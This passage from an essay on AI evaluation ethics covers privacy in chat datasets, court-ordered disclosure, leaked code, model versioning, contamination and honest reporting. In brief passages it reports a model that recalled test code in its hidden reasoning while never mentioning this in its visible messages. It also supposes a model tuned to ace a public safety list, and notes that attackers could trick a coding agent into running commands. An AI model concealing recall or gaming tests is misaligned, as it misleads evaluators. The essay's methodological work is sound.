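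The WildChat team automatically removed names and replaced IP addresses with codes. Mireshghallah's group found that removing identifiers leaves some sensitive information in place, because a person can describe a sexual problem or an illness without giving a name. WildChat also makes the full text permanently public, including information about people who never saw a consent form, such as the journalists' sources.

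In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that lets staff study how people use Claude without reading the conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups with too few people and checks the rest for private information. In a sample of a million conversations, the largest category was coding. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

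This method can describe a company's actual customers and uncover uses that nobody thought to ask about, while revealing very little to the public. But the company still processes the private conversations, and outsiders have to trust its choices about what to ask and what to publish. For example, it could leave out a finding that its chatbot was making lonely users lonelier.

**Court-ordered disclosure.** The newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles in ordinary use. They asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, but later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He reasoned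 that the smaller sample, the removal of identifiers and the court's confidentiality rules gave users enough protection.

A random sample of 20 million conversations is excellent evidence about rare events. If an expert with a reliable method found no copied articles in it, the true rate would be below about one in 6.7 million conversations, with 95% confidence. The plaintiffs also don't have to rely on OpenAI to choose which conversations are relevant. But OpenAI said that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, about 2,000 were relevant, and the other 19,998,000 were disclosed to lawyers and experts without anyone asking the users.

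Removing names may not protect every user whose conversations are disclosed. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon used the searches to identify a 62-year-old woman in Georgia. The court's rules make a similar exposure much less likely here, because the recipients can't publish the conversations or use them for other purposes. Those limits also make the disclosure of little use to other researchers.

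For most questions about real use, it would be better for independent researchers to write the analysis, have the company run it, and receive only totals that leave out small groups. An auditor could check that the company ran the analysis as written. The EU's new right of access to ChatGPT data might eventually allow something like this. Researchers would still need volunteered chats when the exact words matter, and courts will still need the power to order disclosure when a company has a reason to hide the answer.

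### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In September 2020, researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension. Thousands of volunteers installed it to send the researchers copies of the political ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown each one. Facebook's own archive of political ads left out much of the information about targeting. The researchers published the results through their project, the Ad Observatory.

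That October, before the presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop. On August 3, 2021, it disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its data tools. Facebook said the extension collected information about users who had not installed it or consented, and that the company had acted in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Facebook had good reason to take this kind of risk seriously. Years earlier, about 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz from a Cambridge University researcher, and the app also collected data about their friends. The people who installed it could not consent for their friends, just as a chatbot user cannot consent for a brother. Facebook later estimated that the data of up to 87 million people had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the scandal led to the FTC's order.

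But the evidence that Ad Observer did anything similar is weak. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the code and found it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends. The technology site Protocol reported that the people who Facebook said had not consented were advertisers. Someone who pays to show a political message to strangers has little claim to anonymity. Two days after the block, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said the block came hours after she told Facebook the team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol.

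Privacy looks to me like a pretext here, at least for banning the whole project. The extension ran inside volunteers' logged-in accounts, so a careless update could have collected much more than ads. Facebook could have addressed that risk by asking for an independent review of each version or the removal of any field that identified a private person.

A company's privacy objection deserves more weight if the company can say whose data is at risk and what the researcher would learn about them, and less if it rejects a change that would remove the risk or shares the same data with paying customers. User privacy is not a valid reason for a chatbot company to ban tests with invented prompts, because those tests contain no user's data.

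A privacy objection can be valid even when it serves the company making it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping 20 million conversations from the newspapers that were suing it, but the conversations belonged to people who hadn't agreed to share them. Wang had reason both to question OpenAI's motives and to require the removal of identifying details.

### Choosing records to test a medical chatbot

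A hospital wants to test a chatbot that reads a patient's notes and answers questions about their medicines. It can use synthetic records of invented patients, redacted records of real ones, or the originals.

Synthetic records put no patient at risk if doctors write them from scratch. If a model trained on real notes generates them, it might repeat a real patient's details. Invented notes are also usually too tidy to test accuracy well. They seldom contain a doctor's private abbreviations, two contradictory allergy lists or a mistyped dose. The chatbot will probably do better on them than on the hospital's own notes, so 300 invented cases without an error are weak evidence of its error rate on the wards.

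Redaction keeps most of that mess but removes facts the chatbot may need. The usual American method deletes 18 kinds of identifiers, including every date more exact than the year. Without those dates, a record doesn't show whether a patient took two drugs an hour or six months apart. Redaction software may also delete "Parkinson" as a surname when it refers to the disease. It also misses some identifiers. If it catches 99% of them and each record has 20, about 18% of the records will still contain at least one.

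The original records give the most accurate result for that hospital, though not necessarily for others. If the hospital includes only patients who consent, it may miss the sickest, who are least able to respond to a consent request. Using the records would expose patients' illnesses to the testers and, if an outside company hosts the model, to that company. Running an open-weight model inside the hospital avoids exposing the records to an outside company, but the result then applies only to that model.

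The hospital should start with several thousand synthetic cases to find the obvious faults. It could then run the chatbot on 300 original records and on redacted copies of them, using a computer it controls. If the chatbot makes 12 serious errors on the originals and 30 on the copies, redaction is causing many of the errors and the hospital shouldn't rely on redacted records for that task. If the numbers are close and the errors are mostly the same, it can use redacted records for the larger test and avoid using the other patients' originals.

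Tests with realistic records can also miss how real people use a chatbot. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios. Chatbots working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure. The hospital can look for the same problem by asking volunteers to play invented patients, without opening any real records.

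## Source integrity: where models, data and records come from

"Source integrity" here means three duties that researchers owe to anyone who relies on their results, though the term has no settled legal meaning. Researchers should obtain their materials lawfully, know exactly what those materials are, and report them faithfully. For example, a hospital that tests a chatbot on patients' notes learns little if it can't say which version it tested.

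A researcher can fail in any one of these duties while meeting the other two. Someone who tests a model on pirated textbooks may still identify every edition and publish every result. Someone who pays for an account and reports honestly may not notice that the provider replaced the model halfway through the test. Someone with a licensed model and perfect records can run a test five times and publish only the best score.

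### Bought and pirated books

The best-known American ruling on lawful acquisition, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerns training rather than testing. Anthropic downloaded over seven million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, which its contractors cut apart, scanned and threw away. Three authors sued. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that training on the books was fair use, and that scanning the purchased books was too, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he held that Anthropic had no right to keep the pirated copies in a permanent library.

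Anthropic had called its collection a "research library". Its lawyer conceded at the hearing that this did not excuse taking textbooks: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose." Buying a copy later doesn't undo the infringement, although Fortune (2025) quotes Alsup as saying it may affect the damages.

Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book they could have bought, even if they used it fairly and deleted it at once. He didn't need that rule to decide the case, and other judges may not adopt it. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court reasoned that a download from a pirate library has to be judged together with the training it was for.

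The Anthropic case is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. The parties agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed, but such appeals normally concern a settlement's terms rather than fair use. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that authors outside the settlement can still bring their own claims.

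Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a chatbot has memorized a novel and needs the text to compare with the chatbot's answers. They can buy a paperback and scan it. Using a pirated copy would save a few dollars, but it would give the chatbot's developer an easy way to attack the study.

### The text-mining exemption

Ebooks often have digital locks, which Section 1201 normally forbids the evaluator to break. One temporary exemption covers text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in a large collection of works. According to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking*, the researcher must be affiliated with a university, the copies must be lawfully obtained, and the university must keep them secure. Researchers may use AI tools for scholarly mining.

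Since 2024, a university has also been able to let researchers from other nonprofit universities use its collection for their own projects. These researchers must log in through a secure connection and can't take a copy away. If a trade association reasonably believes that its members' works are in the collection, it can ask how the university protects them. The rulemaking record contained no reports of security breaches.

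The exemption seems useful in practice. In August 2026, the Authors Alliance and Library Copyright Alliance's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* listed Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago and Dartmouth among the universities whose researchers had relied on it or asked for guidance. But it doesn't help a journalist or an independent auditor, who would have to scan the paperback.

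European law also makes lawful access a condition. A 2019 EU directive lets research organizations mine works they can lawfully access, and Britain lets anyone with lawful access do so for noncommercial research. Contracts can't override either right. Data protection law separately governs whether a researcher may use personal data in the collection.

### Whether researchers may study leaked material

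Some of the most interesting material was never meant to be public. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied. About a week after the announcement, the weights leaked on the forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, through a file included in a release.

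Three research papers handled the Claude Code leak differently. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined a circulated copy of the code and compared it with ten other agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a similar study, excluded Claude Code because it had no published source repository. *SDAD* (2026) used press reports that put the leak at about 512,000 lines, but did not treat them as proof of how much of the code AI had written.

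The argument for studying leaked material has five premises:

1. The researcher didn't cause the leak.
2. The material is already public, so studying it does no further harm.
3. The results would benefit the public, and there is no lawful way to get them.
4. Using the material doesn't reward wrongdoing.
5. The material is genuine.

Researchers who had no part in a leak still have only limited legal protection, because downloading the leaked material makes a new copy. In 1992 a US federal appeals court ruled that fair use did not cover Atari's copying of a Nintendo program from source code it had obtained by misleading the Copyright Office. In 2013 the English High Court stopped computer scientists from publishing how a car immobilizer worked, partly because they had taken the algorithm from software of doubtful origin. Their paper came out two years later.

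American trade-secret law can also apply to people who use a secret they know was disclosed by accident. But wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* points out that the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to protect it. It is also hard to call code secret once thousands of strangers have copied it.

The argument that the harm has already happened is stronger when many copies of the leaked material exist. *Money Over Morals* (2023) used this argument to justify studying leaked files from the Conti ransomware gang, and the researchers also promised not to identify anyone. By the time Anthropic had narrowed its takedown notice, one more person reading its code made almost no difference. The notice had removed about 8,100 code repositories, including legitimate ones, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). Anthropic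 then withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 copies of it, according to Analytics Insight.

Publishing what the leaked code reveals can still do harm. VentureBeat (2026) warned that attackers could use the code to design projects that trick Claude Code into running commands. A researcher who finds such a weakness should use coordinated disclosure, as they would if they had found it lawfully.

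The public-interest argument depends largely on whether the researcher had another way to answer the question. Alsup distinguished pirated books from works that nobody could buy or borrow. His example was a 2004 case in which critics of NXIVM, which he called a cult, used parts of a training manual that members had to keep secret. The closest equivalent in AI is a chatbot's hidden instructions, which are usually short and not for sale, and might include an instruction to recommend its maker's products. The argument is much weaker for LLaMA, because researchers could apply for access.

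Claude Code is a harder case. Barbaste and colleagues say readers should be able to check their claims about its structure against Anthropic's public development kit and the released program. That makes the study more trustworthy, but it also suggests the researchers could have learned some of the same things without the leak.

*Ethical conundrums* (2025) raises the question of whether using hacked data condones hacking or even encourages more of it. This is a serious concern if a thief wants publicity, but not if a company published its own code by mistake. The LLaMA leak is in between. Nobody needed to break into Meta's computers, but a company may share less next time if researchers ignore the conditions on which it shares a model.

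Ethicists can reach opposite conclusions about stolen data even when they agree on the facts. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, imagine that thieves publish a hiring company's AI model and its applicants' files. Researchers could use both to look for bias, but many applicants want every copy deleted. A utilitarian would favor the study because far more people would benefit than suffer, while a Kantian would reject it because it would use the applicants merely as a means. The Kantian objection rests on the applicants' privacy, so it is much weaker if the researchers delete the files and test only the model on invented applicants, but they could not then count how many real people the model had treated unfairly.

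Leaked material may also be fake, altered or out of date. WatchGuard's *Claude Code's Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity* describes how criminals exploited interest in the leak, so a download might contain malware. Even a genuine copy soon goes out of date. Barbaste and colleagues had code from March but were describing agents as of July, and they call this part of their study "the weakest link on reproducibility". A chatbot can also invent text and present it as its hidden instructions. The text is more likely to be real if the chatbot gives the same wording in several new conversations.

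The five premises seldom all hold. They come closest to holding for a short set of hidden instructions, or for code that a company released by accident and thousands of people already have. In those cases, researchers should keep the copy private, quote as little as possible, say where it came from and check their findings against the released product. They shouldn't use stolen weights if they can apply for access or answer the question with an open-weight model. In either case, they should go to an ethics board first. The Menlo Report, a guide to ethics in computer science research, suggests this for reusing existing data, according to *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023).

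### Knowing which model was tested

A product name such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT" doesn't identify a model precisely enough for anyone to repeat a test. Even a model name can be an alias that the provider later points to a newer version. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) sets a good example by recording both the name requested, "claude-haiku-4-5", and the dated version it stood for, "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001", along with the effort setting and the tools the model could use.

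For a downloaded model, the researcher can record a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file almost certainly changes the hash, so two laboratories that get the same hash can be confident that they have the same file. They should use a modern method such as SHA-256 rather than MD5, an older one that is still common, because since 2004 it has been possible to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

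A hash identifies a file but doesn't show where it came from. For instance, *Weights* (2026), an anonymous upload to the research archive Zenodo, comes with an MD5 hash. Anyone can use the hash to check that their download is complete, but to find out who trained the model and on what data, they need a statement from the developer, ideally with a digital signature.

Researchers can't calculate a hash for a hosted model because they never receive the file. A dated version name helps, but the rest of the product can still change. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI can change the instructions for its coding agent, Codex, from its servers without updating the program on the user's computer. Mistral has tested different instructions for its agent on different users, so two people with the same version might get different results. A provider that suspects distillation may also alter its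 answers.

An outside researcher can look for unannounced changes by sending a fixed set of harmless prompts before, during and after the test. If a change affects 5% of answers, 50 prompts have a 92% chance of including at least one affected answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The researcher should first repeat the prompts several times to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. This method may miss a change that affects only dangerous subjects, so it supplements the provider's own version records rather than replacing them.

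### When the test is in the training data

Even if researchers know exactly which model they tested, its score may be misleading because the test questions were in its training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes published tests and their answers.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, but its training data included a fifth of the test questions with their answers, and it has memorized them all. Its expected score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. Another model that scores 65% without having seen any of the questions is better, but ranks lower.

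A developer might train a model to refuse every request on a public list of harmful prompts. The model would then get a perfect score on a safety test that uses the list, but might still answer new requests for the same information.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell when a model remembers a test. The researchers had coding agents fill in missing parts of existing software projects. In 64% of its samples, GLM 5.3 wrote in its reasoning that it recalled the project's original code, but it never mentioned this in its visible messages. The other four models mentioned such recall in their messages in at most 1% of samples, but the researchers couldn't read their reasoning, so those models may have remembered just as much.

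The GLM result measures the model's self-reported recall, and doesn't show how much contamination raised its score. Researchers can estimate that effect by testing models on new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of the effect. Contamination is therefore a good reason to doubt a small lead on an old public test, but it doesn't explain most of what the best models can do.

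Keeping the questions secret prevents most contamination, but readers then can't check whether the questions are fair. Researchers can publish a sample, along with a hash of the file containing the rest. If they release the file later, readers can use the hash to check that the researchers didn't change the questions after seeing the results. The provider of a hosted model still receives every question, so researchers should get a written promise that it won't train on them.

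### Reporting the whole test

To report results faithfully, researchers first need to keep the original prompts and outputs, because a summary can hide scoring mistakes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* prints the transcripts of two runs and specifies what it leaves out, such as long results from the agent's tools.

Keeping everything can conflict with people's wish to have their data deleted. In the example from Kohno and colleagues, the researchers have to keep the stolen files after publishing because the company might challenge their results. With lawfully collected data, researchers can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance what they will need to defend their findings and deleting the rest.

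They also need to report every attempt. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later placed 32nd. Meta had called the entry experimental in its announcement, but many readers took the ranking to describe the released model.

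That month Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, but choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value, or about 20 points if the standard deviation is 10.

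Access terms can also subtly distort what readers learn. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions, but their contract stopped Epoch from saying so until OpenAI announced its o3 model that December and reported that it had solved over 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

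There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 the following April, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had changed its set of problems, so the gap doesn't prove that access inflated the first score. But readers in December should have been told that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and seen most of the answers.

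Disclosure can be short. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) names its company and government funders in one sentence. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), a study of Claude Code, says that the author also used Claude Code to help produce the paper and checked every citation.

Companies that share confidential information often want to see a report before publication, but a right to approve it gives them a way to suppress bad results. When the nonprofit METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report because METR had received sensitive information. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI changed the conclusions. Evaluators should ask for a contract that limits the company to requesting factual corrections and the removal of specified secrets, sets a deadline for its comments, and lets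 the evaluators say when they have removed something.

### A minimal record

Missing records can also hurt a company in court. In *Bartz*, Anthropic took back a spreadsheet showing which books it had used for which models, and Alsup held the evidence gaps against the company. A researcher can avoid this problem with simple records. For most tests, the following would be enough for a stranger to check the work.

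| Part of the record | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Origin | Where each model, dataset and document came from, the date, and the license or permission |
| System | The exact model version and whether the test used an app, a programming interface or a local copy; a SHA-256 hash for downloaded files |
| Settings | The instructions, tools, randomness and reasoning effort, and which safeguards were on |
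| Questions | The full set, or a sample and a hash of the rest; when someone wrote them and whether they were ever public |
| Attempts | The date and number of every run, including failed and discarded ones |
| Outputs | The original answers, with a note of anything removed |
| Scoring | The rules, who or what applied them, and how often the graders disagreed |
| Interests | Funding, access terms, any company review and the changes it led to |

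Some of this, such as patients' notes or a working jailbreak, can't be public. The researcher can give those parts to an independent reviewer, if the law allows it, and publish the rest. With the saved outputs and scoring rules, the reviewer could recalculate the results even after the provider had withdrawn the model.
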